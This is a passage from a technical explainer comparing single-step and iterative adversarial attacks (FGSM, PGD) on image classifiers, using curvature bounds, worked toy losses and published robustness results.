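20-step PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM did in every combination of dataset, network and defence they report. The benefit of further gradients falls off quickly. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, going from one gradient to 20 lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, and going from 20 to 100 lowered it by only another 1.75. In one case, a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet with an added defence, accuracy was very slightly higher under 100 steps than under 20.

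Networks trained with only single-step attacks can have a wider gap between their accuracy under FGSM and under PGD. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports one with 62.00% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM but 47.66% under 10-step PGD. The paper's own single-step method has a smaller gap, with 68.44% under FGSM and 59.33% under 50-step PGD. In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), an undefended ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 81.48% to 17.09% under FGSM and 2.00% under 10-step PGD, at the large radius of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale.

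If the size of the gap between the two attacks depends on how far the loss is from linear, training that makes the loss more linear should narrow it. *Batch-in-Batch* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern on CIFAR-10, comparing 10-step PGD with N-FGSM, a single-step attack that starts from random noise, throughout training. On two networks with ordinary adversarial training, PGD's success rate became much higher than N-FGSM's as training went on. The rates stayed close on two networks trained with the paper's own method, whose loss appeared smoother and more linear.

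N-FGSM also had the looser limit in this comparison. Its noise could change a pixel value by up to 2ε, and it then added a step of ε without clipping the result, so the total change could reach 3ε. PGD had to stay within ε and still fooled the ordinary networks more often.

### Comparing attacks at equal cost

All these comparisons are unequal in computation, since an attack with T steps computes T gradients and FGSM computes only one. With the same T gradients, an attacker could instead take a single step from each of T random starting points and keep the best result. These single steps could run in parallel, whereas an iterative attack has to take its steps in sequence.

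Tramèr and colleagues found that a small random move followed by one gradient step fooled networks considerably more often than FGSM with the same total perturbation size, whether or not the networks had adversarial training.

Random starts help in the two-variable example too. With ε = 0.6, if the attacker picks a random point in the feasible set, takes one sign step of size 0.6 and clips the result, the loss exceeds 0.3 about 27% of the time. At least one of three independent starts succeeds about 60% of the time, while I-FGSM, which also uses three gradients, always succeeds.

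Random starts become much less useful as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the loss is the average of 1,000 copies of the two-variable loss, each with its own u and v, and the attack still succeeds when the loss exceeds 0.3. I-FGSM moves every pair as before and again reaches 0.42. A single step from a random start does well on some pairs and badly on others. Its average loss is about 0.155, slightly less than the 0.18 that FGSM reaches from the original point, and it typically varies by only about 0.006 between starts, so even a million starts would almost certainly fail. The inputs of a real network interact, so its loss does not split into independent pairs like this. But a random start would still have to work for a great many pixels at once, while each new gradient gives a separate correction for every pixel.

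Experiments with PGD give indirect evidence on how to use a fixed number of gradients. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained handwritten-digit classifier using a radius of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
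| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Adding 60 steps to a single 40-step run, at one gradient each, lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Adding restarts to the 40-step run instead took 760 more gradients and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, so each gradient used for restarts contributed much less. The longer run may have done better partly because it could move pixel values further. Forty steps of 0.01 cover a distance of 0.4, but the full range allowed for a pixel value is 0.6 wide. If the starting points were uniformly random, about a third of the pixel values would have started too far from any given edge to reach it.

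Doldo and colleagues found even smaller gains from restarts on seven defended CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. They allowed 500 gradients per image and restarted PGD from a random point whenever it began to cycle. On four of the networks, restarting used 11 to 14 times as many gradients on images that survived the attack, but lowered accuracy by only 0.25 to 0.34 points. On the other three, accuracy changed by 0.1 points or less. These restarts followed runs that had already taken many steps, so the results don't directly measure how well single steps from many starting points would work.

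An iterative attack also takes less computation than its maximum number of steps suggests, if it stops as soon as it succeeds. Doldo and colleagues used PGD to attack an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a radius ε of 4/255 and steps of ε/4, and the median number of steps needed to fool it was three. On 12 defended networks, the median among the fooled images was two or three. The attack started from the original image, so after three steps no pixel value had changed by more than three quarters of the radius. For at least half of the images it fooled, PGD therefore needed at most two more gradients than FGSM and a smaller perturbation than FGSM would have used.

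Most of an iterative attack's computation goes to images it fails to fool. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, PGD computed about five gradients on average for each image it fooled and 542 for each image it did not, even though it stopped whenever it began to cycle.

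## The shape of the loss around an input

A second gradient helps an attack only if it differs from the first. For a smooth loss, the Hessian describes how quickly the gradient changes. It is the matrix of second derivatives, and its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope along input coordinate i changes as coordinate j increases.

### When one gradient is enough

Add up the absolute values of all the Hessian entries at one point, and let M be the largest such sum anywhere in the feasible set. By Taylor's theorem, a perturbation δ changes the loss by

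g·δ + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

where g is the gradient at the original image x and the Hessian entries come from some point on the line between x and x + δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit, no δᵢ can exceed ε in absolute value, so the second term lies between −ε²M/2 and ε²M/2. FGSM makes the first term as large as possible, ε‖g‖₁, and therefore

FGSM's gain ≥ ε‖g‖₁ − ε²M/2

No perturbation in the set can increase the loss by more than ε‖g‖₁ + ε²M/2, so FGSM's optimisation gap is at most ε²M. A single gradient step is therefore nearly optimal when εM is small compared with ‖g‖₁. Doubling the radius doubles the predicted increase but at least quadruples the possible error, because M may be higher in the larger set.

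I-FGSM with a step size of ε/T takes T small FGSM steps. The same inequality applies to each of them, with ε/T in place of ε and the current gradient gₜ in place of g, so one step gains at least (ε/T)‖gₜ‖₁ − (ε/T)²M/2. Adding up the T steps gives

I-FGSM's gain ≥ (ε/T) Σ‖gₜ‖₁ − ε²M/(2T)

Each step has a possible error T² times smaller than FGSM's, and there are T steps, so the total possible error is T times smaller. Twenty steps remove 95% of FGSM's possible error, and going from 20 to 100 removes only another 4%. This resembles the diminishing returns in the experiments described above, although those PGD runs used a different step size.

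The two-variable loss u − 2u² + 0.5v provides a check. Its only non-zero second derivative is −4, so M is 4.

| Attack | Radius | Predicted gain | Possible error | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| FGSM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| I-FGSM, 3 steps | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The guaranteed and actual gains are equal because the curvature is the same everywhere and every step moves u by the full step size, so the error always equals its bound. If the loss curved upward along some inputs and downward along others, the errors would partly cancel and the attacks would gain more than guaranteed. FGSM's guarantee is highest at a step length of ‖g‖₁/M = 1.5/4 = 0.375, which matches the best step length found earlier.

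### Kinks in ReLU networks

M is a poor guide to ReLU networks. They are piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of the class scores are zero within any one region. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) shows that all the second derivatives of the loss then come from the final loss function, which turns the scores into a single number.

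For cross-entropy, that function is convex, meaning it never curves downward. An FGSM step that stays inside one region therefore increases the loss by at least as much as the linear approximation predicts. The loss can bend downward only at a boundary between regions, where a ReLU switches on or off and the gradient jumps. The Hessian doesn't exist at these boundaries, so M doesn't include the jumps.

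A kinked version of the two-variable loss shows how misleading this can be:

L(u, v) = u − 3·max(0, u − 0.25) + 0.5v

The slope in u is 1 up to u = 0.25 and −2 beyond it. The Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so M would be zero and FGSM with a radius of 0.6 should raise the loss by the predicted 0.9, but it lowers the loss by 0.15. I-FGSM with three steps of 0.2 visits the same points as it did on the smooth loss and raises the loss by 0.5, out of a possible 0.55.

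A bound that covers kinks as well as curvature uses the change in the gradient along the attack's path. The total change in loss is the average, along the line from x to x + δ, of the dot product of the local gradient and δ. Let D be the average of ‖∇L(x + sδ) − g‖₁ as s goes from 0 to 1, where δ is FGSM's perturbation. Then

FGSM's gain ≥ ε(‖g‖₁ − D)

In the kinked example, the last 0.35 of the 0.6 that u travels lies beyond the kink, where the gradient differs from g by 3. D is therefore 1.75, and the guaranteed gain is 0.6 × (1.5 − 1.75) = −0.15, which is again the actual one. For I-FGSM, each step has its own Dₜ, measured from the gradient at the start of that step:

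I-FGSM's gain ≥ (ε/T) Σ(‖gₜ‖₁ − Dₜ)

I-FGSM recomputes the gradient at every step, so after crossing a kink it follows a wrong gradient only until the next step begins, while FGSM follows one for the whole remaining distance.

### Local maxima

Both two-variable losses are concave, so any local maximum in the feasible set is also the global maximum there. FGSM fails on them only because the gradient changes along its path. Smaller steps solve that problem, but they can't get an attack past a local maximum on losses that have higher ones elsewhere.

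Suppose an attack starts at u = 0, can change this single input by at most 5, and tries to maximize the loss L(u) = u³ − 6u² + 9u. From u = 0, the loss rises to 4 at u = 1, falls back to 0 at u = 3, and climbs to 20 at u = 5. FGSM moves in one step to u = 5, the maximum within the radius. I-FGSM with ten steps of 0.5 stops at u = 1 after two steps because the gradient there is zero. PGD with small steps and a random start reaches that maximum only if it begins above u = 3, which happens one time in five.

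I-FGSM's guarantee still holds in this example, but the gradients it depends on shrink to zero. When the gradient changes rapidly, FGSM's prediction is unreliable, and an iterative attack can do better if it reaches a high enough local maximum.

Local maxima can occur even within one linear region of a ReLU network. A convex loss on a cube is highest at a corner, and several corners may be local maxima. This could happen if one set of pixel changes moves the input towards one wrong class and the opposite changes move it towards another.

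### Measuring how straight the loss is

Computing M for a real network is impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its Hessian has about 9.4 million entries, and computing M requires summing them at every point in the feasible set. Researchers instead use measures of the loss over inputs that take less computation.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, define gradient alignment as the average of

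cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))

over the images x and over random points η in the feasible set. If the gradient has the same direction everywhere, the alignment is 1 and FGSM is optimal. A value near 0 means that the gradient at a random point is typically almost perpendicular to the original one. The smooth two-variable loss has a gradient alignment of 0.995 at a radius of 0.1, where FGSM is exactly optimal, and 0.57 at a radius of 0.6, where it fails.

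Networks with random weights have high alignment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that in a very wide random network with one convolutional layer, the cosine is at least 0.5 at any radius and close to 1 at small radii. Before training, their ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 had an alignment of 0.85 at a radius of 8/255. While they trained it on FGSM examples, the average loss under PGD stayed at or below 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM until around epoch 23, when the alignment suddenly collapsed.

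Measuring the loss at random points can make it look closer to linear than it is in the directions that attacks use. In another test, Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the ℓ∞ size of a perturbation at 8/255 and set some entries to zero to vary its ℓ2 length. The linear approximation of the loss became less accurate as the ℓ2 length grew. Its error was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random corners of the ℓ∞ ball, both in a normally trained network and in one trained with PGD.

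*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) compares the gradient with the direction in which the loss curves most strongly. In a normally trained ResNet-18, the average absolute cosine between the two was 0.43, against about 0.02 for two random directions. The gradient therefore changes unusually fast along its own direction, which is a likely reason that iterative attacks beat single-step ones.

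Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, use a measure that looks for the worst case instead of averaging over random points:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ in S of |L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) − g·δ|

The quantity γ is the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere in the feasible set S. Its definition doesn't use second derivatives, so it also applies where the loss has kinks. FGSM gains at least ε‖g‖₁ − γ, and no perturbation can gain more than ε‖g‖₁ + γ, so FGSM's optimisation gap is at most 2γ. For the smooth two-variable loss with a radius of 0.6, γ is 0.72, which limits the gap to 1.44. The actual gap is 0.245.

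Finding γ is a difficult maximisation problem. Qin and colleagues searched for the maximum with 50 gradient steps, so the true values may be higher than their estimates. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, using different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and accuracy under their strongest attack was 0%. With four or more, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%.

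If γ is 10, the linear approximation is almost useless for predicting the loss, since a loss of 2.3 already guarantees a wrong label among ten classes. If γ is 0.1, FGSM's loss is within 0.2 of the maximum. A gap that small could still change the label of an image near the threshold, so PGD may fool such a network on some images that FGSM misses.

Larger networks show a similar difference between normal and robust training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* studies ImageNet networks using another measure based on random points.

 

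This 2024 study compares the loss at a point between two random perturbations of an image with the value that a straight line between them would give. Over 10,000 images, the average squared error was about a hundred times smaller in two robust networks than in a normally trained one, so the loss departed from the line by about a tenth as much. Some of this difference may reflect gentler slopes, because scaling down the whole loss would shrink the error too.

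### Training for a straighter loss

If curvature explains the gap between single-step and iterative attacks, reducing the curvature should make FGSM almost as effective as PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10, then for another 20 epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool, an iterative attack. They measured curvature by how much the gradient changed over a small, finite distance, so the measure also includes kinks in the loss. The extra training greatly reduced the curvature. The table shows accuracy with a radius of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale.

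| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After the extra training | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between FGSM and 20-step PGD shrank from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out the paradox that the second network is more robust but also easier to attack, in that a simple attack works nearly as well as a complex one.

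Training on adversarial examples changes more than curvature, so they also tried penalising curvature directly. Their method, curvature regularisation, adds a penalty to the training loss:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

Here z is a vector of length 1 in the FGSM direction and h is a short distance. The penalty is small if the gradient barely changes along the start of FGSM's path. Training with the penalty raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD with a radius of 8 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger network reached 41.4%, and PGD with 40 or 100 steps lowered that only to 41.1%. Reducing curvature therefore seems to account for much of the benefit of adversarial training, but not all of it.

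Qin and colleagues instead penalised γ, along with the change in loss that the gradient predicts. On CIFAR-10, switching from weaker to stronger attacks lowered their network's accuracy from 53.32% to 51.14%, and an adversarially trained network's from 54.43% to 48.79%. All these attacks were iterative, and the stronger ones also targeted each wrong class in turn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra gradients. On ImageNet, with a radius of 4/255, their method reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. It used two gradient steps per training image instead of 30, and training took 7 hours instead of 36.

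An attack's gain depends on how steep the loss is as well as how close to linear it is, so these results need not contradict the argument that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Qin and colleagues prove that a perturbation can change the loss by at most |g·δ| + γ, so a network whose loss is nearly linear is robust if the slope is also small.

Upward curvature can also help the attacker by bringing adversarial examples closer to the image. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 to change the label, and the gradient has length 1. If the loss is linear, the attacker needs a step of length 1. If it curves upward along the gradient with a second derivative of 4, a step of 0.5 is enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive general bounds of this kind for quadratic losses. Downward curvature, by contrast, makes a single step overshoot.

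### Many maxima of similar height

The closer the loss is to linear around an input, the less an attack gains from computing extra gradients. When the loss curves, an iterative attack could still end at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this on five handwritten digits and five CIFAR-10 images. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image until the loss stopped rising, on both a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one.

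The runs ended at many different maxima, which were about as far apart as two random points in the feasible set typically are (about 41% of the distance between opposite corners). The perturbations were also nearly perpendicular to each other. Yet for each image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Along a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point.

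If nearly all the maxima that PGD can reach have about the same loss, it hardly matters which one a run finds. If most are high enough to change the label, the first run will probably succeed, and if most are too low, restarting will seldom help. This fits the small gains from restarts in the experiments described earlier.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that a much higher, isolated maximum could still exist. With 100,000 starts, PGD would almost certainly find any maximum that attracts more than 0.005% of starting points. But a region can be wide in every direction and still contain a far smaller share of the points. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a region that covers 99% of the allowed range of every pixel value fills only about 1/25,000,000,000,000 of the feasible set.

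Clustering also does not prove that the losses are close to the true maximum. Suppose a loss is the average of 1,000 copies of the cubic above, each with its own input. From a random start, PGD takes about a fifth of the inputs to the peak of 20 and the rest to the peak of 4, so the final loss is nearly always close to 7.2. Different runs reach different maxima, and even the best of 100,000 runs would reach only about 8, although the true maximum is 20. Real networks may not behave like this, but restarting the same attack cannot show that they don't.

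### Smoothness does not measure robustness

Robust networks often have smoother losses. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested whether smoothness could serve as a measure of robustness, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Durgule trained two copies of a small convolutional network with 20-step PGD, one with a radius of 0.1 and the other with a radius of 0.2, and then compared successive gradients along PGD's path for 3,000 images that each network classified correctly.

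| Training radius | Average cosine at the first step | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.758 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The network with the much less stable gradient was far more robust at a radius of 0.2. However, Durgule recorded the gradients at a radius of 0.1, so this comparison mixes two feasible sets. At 0.1, the networks' robust accuracies were only 2.3 points apart, while their cosines still differed widely. The conclusion therefore holds for either comparison, although it rests on one small architecture and one dataset.

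Gradient alignment is a cosine, so it ignores the length of the gradient and cannot show how steep the loss is. A logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had a gradient alignment of exactly 1, yet FGSM raised its error rate to 99%.

Steepness can also be concentrated in particular pixels. In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted rows and columns of constant pixels into CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-18 on the enlarged images. Its accuracy was 95.63% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. When they reset the inserted pixels to their constant values after the attack, accuracy returned to 88.11%, so most of the damage had come from pixels that never varied in training. This doesn't show that the network was robust to changes in the original pixels, because the attack did not take the reset into account.

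### Landscapes over weights

All the measurements so far describe how the loss changes with the input while the weights stay fixed. Much of the research on "flat" and "sharp" losses instead varies the weights, and the two landscapes can behave very differently.

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) studied how the loss changes with the weights. A small change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to a distant part of the allowed set, which makes the gradient with respect to the weights jump. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, training with a larger perturbation radius led to sharper minima. Adversarial training can therefore make the loss smoother over inputs but rougher over weights.

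Walter and colleagues combined the two landscapes. They followed PGD's path through the input space and, at each point, measured the sharpness of the loss over the weights of the final layer. Their measure is

‖w‖² · Σ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · Σ φᵢ²

where w is the final layer's weights, ŷⱼ is the probability of class j, and φ is the list of features that the final layer receives. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255, the sharpness rose to a peak where the predicted label changed. It then fell almost to zero while the loss remained high. Walter and colleagues call this flat region of wrong answers the uncanny valley.

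The middle factor of the formula explains the pattern. With two classes, it is 0.5 when both have a probability of 50% and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%, whether or not that class is correct. The measure therefore largely tracks the network's confidence. Walter and colleagues could also change the measure without retraining, by multiplying the final layer's weights by a constant. This changes the loss and its sharpness but not the predicted labels, so worst-case accuracy stays the same.

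Within one linear region, the curvature of the loss with respect to the input becomes small when the network is very confident, because it depends on the predicted class probabilities. The slope can still be small or large. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the class scores is close to zero when the network is confidently right, and has a length of about √2, the highest possible value, when it is confidently wrong. A successful attack on a confident, correct prediction therefore starts where the loss is nearly flat, passes through a sharp bend near the decision boundary, and continues up a steep slope, but FGSM computes its only gradient at the start, before the bend.

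## Why an attack confined to a smaller set can succeed more often

An iterative attack limited to smaller changes to the image can still beat a single-step attack. Tighter limits never help a perfect attacker, so the single-step attack must be missing good perturbations that its own limits allow.

### The gap inequality

Let S be a feasible set, S′ a smaller set inside it, and V(S) the highest loss in S. One attack searches S and falls short of V(S) by an optimisation gap G. Another searches S′ and falls short of V(S′) by a gap G′.

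1. Every perturbation in S′ is also in S, so V(S′) ≤ V(S).
2. The attacks reach losses of V(S) − G and V(S′) − G′.
3. The attack on S′ therefore reaches the higher loss exactly when G − G′ > V(S) − V(S′).

The right-hand side is the cost of the tighter limits, and the left-hand side is the benefit of searching better. The two-variable loss u − 2u² + 0.5v gives a large benefit and a small cost:

| Attack | Radius | Highest loss available | Gap | Loss reached |
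|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.625 | 1.125 | −0.5 |
| I-FGSM, 3 steps | 0.6 | 0.425 | 0.005 | 0.42 |

Reducing the radius from 1 to 0.6 lowers the maximum possible loss by 0.2, but I-FGSM falls short of its maximum by 1.12 less than FGSM does, so its loss is 0.92 higher. FGSM's loss is at most about 0.281 at any radius, and a perfect attack would exceed that with a radius of only 0.32.

How much a smaller radius weakens the best attack depends on how the loss curves. If the loss is concave, an attacker who halves the radius can also halve the best perturbation and keep at least half of the increase in loss. If the loss curves upward, most of the increase may occur near the edge of the larger set, and halving the radius can remove nearly all of it.

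For a real network, nobody knows V(S), but it is at least as high as any loss that an attack on S′ reaches. So when the attack on S′ reaches a higher loss than the attack on S, the difference is a lower bound on the gap of the attack on S. In the example, FGSM's gap is therefore at least 0.92, a bound we can calculate without using the true maximum.

The same reasoning works for success rates. The number of images that have an adversarial example in the set takes the place of the highest loss, and the number of those images that the attack misses takes the place of the gap. In the earlier hypothetical example, the crude step missed 40 of 90 vulnerable images and the careful search missed only 5 of 70. The smaller set had 20 fewer vulnerable images, but the careful search missed 35 fewer, so it succeeded on 65 images and the crude step on 50.

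### A smaller radius

Kurakin and colleagues tested an undefended Inception v3 against a single-step attack towards the least likely class and an iterative version that changed each pixel value by one level per step. The table shows accuracy on all 50,000 validation images. Without an attack, the network classified about 78% of them correctly.

| Radius (0 to 255 scale) | Single step | Iterative | Gradients used by the iterative attack |
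|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 5 |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 10 |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 20 |

With a radius of 2, the iterative attack left fewer images correctly classified than the single-step attack did at any radius tested, including one eight times larger. It beat the best single-step result by 3.9 percentage points, far more than chance would produce with 50,000 images. At a radius of 4, it beat that result by more than 20 points.

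The result is less clear for attacks that raise the loss of the correct label. I-FGSM with a radius of 2 left 31.4% of images correctly classified. FGSM with a radius of 16 left 36.7% in a separate training run. But FGSM's highest reported error rate was 69%, which leaves 31% correctly classified, so I-FGSM with the smallest radius was about level with FGSM's best result.

Later measurements on Inception v3 show a much bigger advantage. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, ran 20-step PGD on 10,000 correctly classified images. With a radius of 0.01 on the 0 to 1 scale, about 2.6 levels out of 255, PGD fooled the network on 99.5% of them. Dong and colleagues, who also counted only correctly classified images, found that FGSM with a radius of 16 levels fooled it on 72.3%. The two studies used different images, but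 that could hardly explain a difference of 27 points.

Moon and colleagues' figures show that reducing the radius to 0.01 made at most 0.5% of images impossible to attack successfully, since no attack can fool the network on more than 100% of them. On this network, nearly every image has an adversarial example within that radius, so an attack's success rate depends almost entirely on how well it searches.

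An iterative attack loses more from a smaller radius when the network has been adversarially trained. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, FGSM lowered accuracy about three quarters as much as 20-step PGD did, both at a radius of 8. If accuracy under PGD fell linearly as the radius grew from 0 to 8, PGD would match FGSM's result at a radius of about 6. This rough estimate suggests that PGD could use a radius about a quarter smaller on that network, compared with more than four fifths smaller on Inception v3.

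### Success that falls as the radius grows

Any adversarial example within a radius of 8 of an image is also within a radius of 16. If an attack succeeds less often as the radius grows, it must be failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

Dong and colleagues found that FGSM's success rate fell in this way at large radii in their test on Inception v3, and they attribute this to its assumption of linearity. The least-likely-class step behaves similarly in the table above, fooling the network on about 1,150 fewer images at a radius of 16 than at 8.

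At a radius of 16, the single-step attack left 29.5% of images correctly classified, while the iterative attack left 0.7%. The single-step attack therefore missed adversarial examples for about 29% of all images. That gap is much larger than the 2.3-point fall from the single-step attack's own best result.

Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to treat any such fall as evidence that the attack is probably flawed. They note that with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 on the 0 to 1 scale, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, so accuracy should be no better than random guessing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists a success rate that does not rise with the radius as one of five signs that a defence is obstructing gradient-based attacks. But Inception v3 had no defence, so the sign can also appear when a single step is too long.

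A steadily rising success rate is weak evidence that an attack works well. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that injects random noise and shows none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. The defence was still vulnerable to an attack that accounts for the randomness when estimating gradients.

An attacker can also prevent the success rate from falling at larger radii without searching much better. After FGSM computes its direction, the attacker can try several shorter steps in that direction and keep the best, without computing more gradients. In the two-variable example, even the best of these steps fails. Minimum-norm attacks avoid the fall automatically. Scionis and colleagues use them to find one perturbation size per image, then count the image as fooled at that radius and every larger one, so the accuracy curve can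 never rise with the radius, even if the attack is poor.

A network is no safer against an attacker with looser limits, because an attacker who may change each pixel by 16 levels can choose a perturbation that changes it by only 2. The 29.5% accuracy under the single-step attack at a radius of 16 is a very loose upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since the iterative attack lowers that bound to about 0.7%.

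### Corners only

A feasible set can also become smaller while its radius stays the same. FGSM almost always ends at a corner of the ℓ∞ cube, while PGD can stop anywhere in it. An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggests that this freedom does not explain PGD's advantage.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, using 10-step PGD with an added final step that moved the perturbation to a corner, so that every pixel value changed by exactly plus or minus 8/255. They then tested the networks with ordinary PGD, using 50 steps and 10 restarts. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs.

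| Attack used in training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 50.48 ± 0.20% |
| PGD moved to corners | 50.64 ± 0.23% |
| FGSM | 0.00 ± 0.00% |

FGSM and the modified PGD both train the network only on corners, so the restriction to corners cannot explain why their results differ so much. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that the important part is searching iteratively for a corner where the loss is high enough.

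These figures measure how robust the networks became, not how often each attack succeeded. The 0.00% also makes the difference between the attacks look larger than it is, because it results from catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness during single-step training. When the researchers stopped FGSM training before the collapse, robust accuracy was 36.35%, about 14 points lower than with either version of PGD.

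Shortening FGSM's step from 8/255 to 7/255, again with early stopping, also raised robust accuracy, from 36.35% to 45.35%. The test radius was still 8/255, so training on smaller perturbations made the network more robust to larger ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute this to the linear approximation being more accurate for smaller perturbations.

In the two-variable example, by contrast, the best corner at a radius of 0.6 is (0.6, 0.6), which FGSM already chooses, and the loss there is only 0.18. I-FGSM reaches a higher loss by leaving the corners and bringing u back to 0.2. In a real image, which has thousands of pixel values, a corner can have much the same effect as a point in the interior. Suppose that u is the average change over 100 pixels, and that each pixel must change by exactly plus or minus 0.6. Raising 71 pixels and lowering 29 gives u = 0.252, almost exactly the best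 value of 0.25. If v is the average change over 100 other pixels, all raised by 0.6, the loss is within 0.00001 of the maximum for the whole cube.

When Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, most pixel changes ended at plus or minus the radius, so the attack made little use of the interior of the allowed set. They saw similar results on ImageNet. Sign steps favour this outcome because a pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign moves steadily in one direction until clipping stops it.

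### Searching the corners without gradients

Moon and colleagues then searched the corners directly, for an attacker who cannot compute gradients and sees only the network's loss on each image submitted. The search starts with every pixel value lowered by ε. It raises values to ε above their originals where this increases the loss, then reverses any of those changes if that increases the loss further. To save queries, it first changes square blocks of pixels together and splits them into smaller blocks later.

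For an image with p pixel values, the set of allowed changes has 2ᵖ corners. Finding the best corner is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. A local search over the corners is guaranteed to reach at least a third of the maximum loss if the loss is never negative and raising a pixel never adds more to it when other pixels are high than when they are low. Moon and colleagues show that even a logistic loss can break the second condition. In their two-pixel example, raising one pixel adds 0.57 to the loss if the other is low and 1.43 if the other is high.

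With a radius of 8, the corner search succeeded on 48.0% of 1,000 images that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had classified correctly. PGD, which used 20 exact gradients and could search the whole cube, succeeded on 47.2%. The corner search needed 1,261 queries on average, and its lead of eight images is too small to show that it is better. But the similar success rates suggest that the corners contain perturbations about as good as those PGD finds anywhere in the cube. In a comparison on 100 images, local search over the corners reached slightly higher losses than PGD.

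The corner search also did better than NES and Bandits, two attacks that had the same limited access to the network but searched the whole cube. NES estimates the gradient from random changes to the image. Bandits does the same, but also uses its earlier estimates and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. On the CIFAR-10 network, NES succeeded on 29.5% of images and Bandits on 38.6%. The next table shows success rates against the undefended Inception v3 on 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with radii on the 0 to 1 scale. The attacks without access to gradients could make up to 10,000 queries per image.

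| Attack | Perturbations searched | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 gradients | Whole cube | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Corner search | Corners | 81.3% | 95.9% | 98.5% |
| Bandits | Whole cube | 72.4% | 91.3% | 94.9% |
| NES | Whole cube | 48.2% | 74.8% | 80.3% |

Although it could use only corners, the corner search did slightly better with a radius of 0.01 than NES did with a radius of 0.05. PGD still beat every attack that lacked gradients, and at the smallest radius it was 18 points ahead of the corner search. The query limit may account for much of this gap, since 10,000 queries are too few to test each pixel value even once. In a separate test with 100,000 queries and a radius of 0.05, the corner search succeeded on 99.9% of 1,000 images, even though it had to produce a particular wrong label for each.

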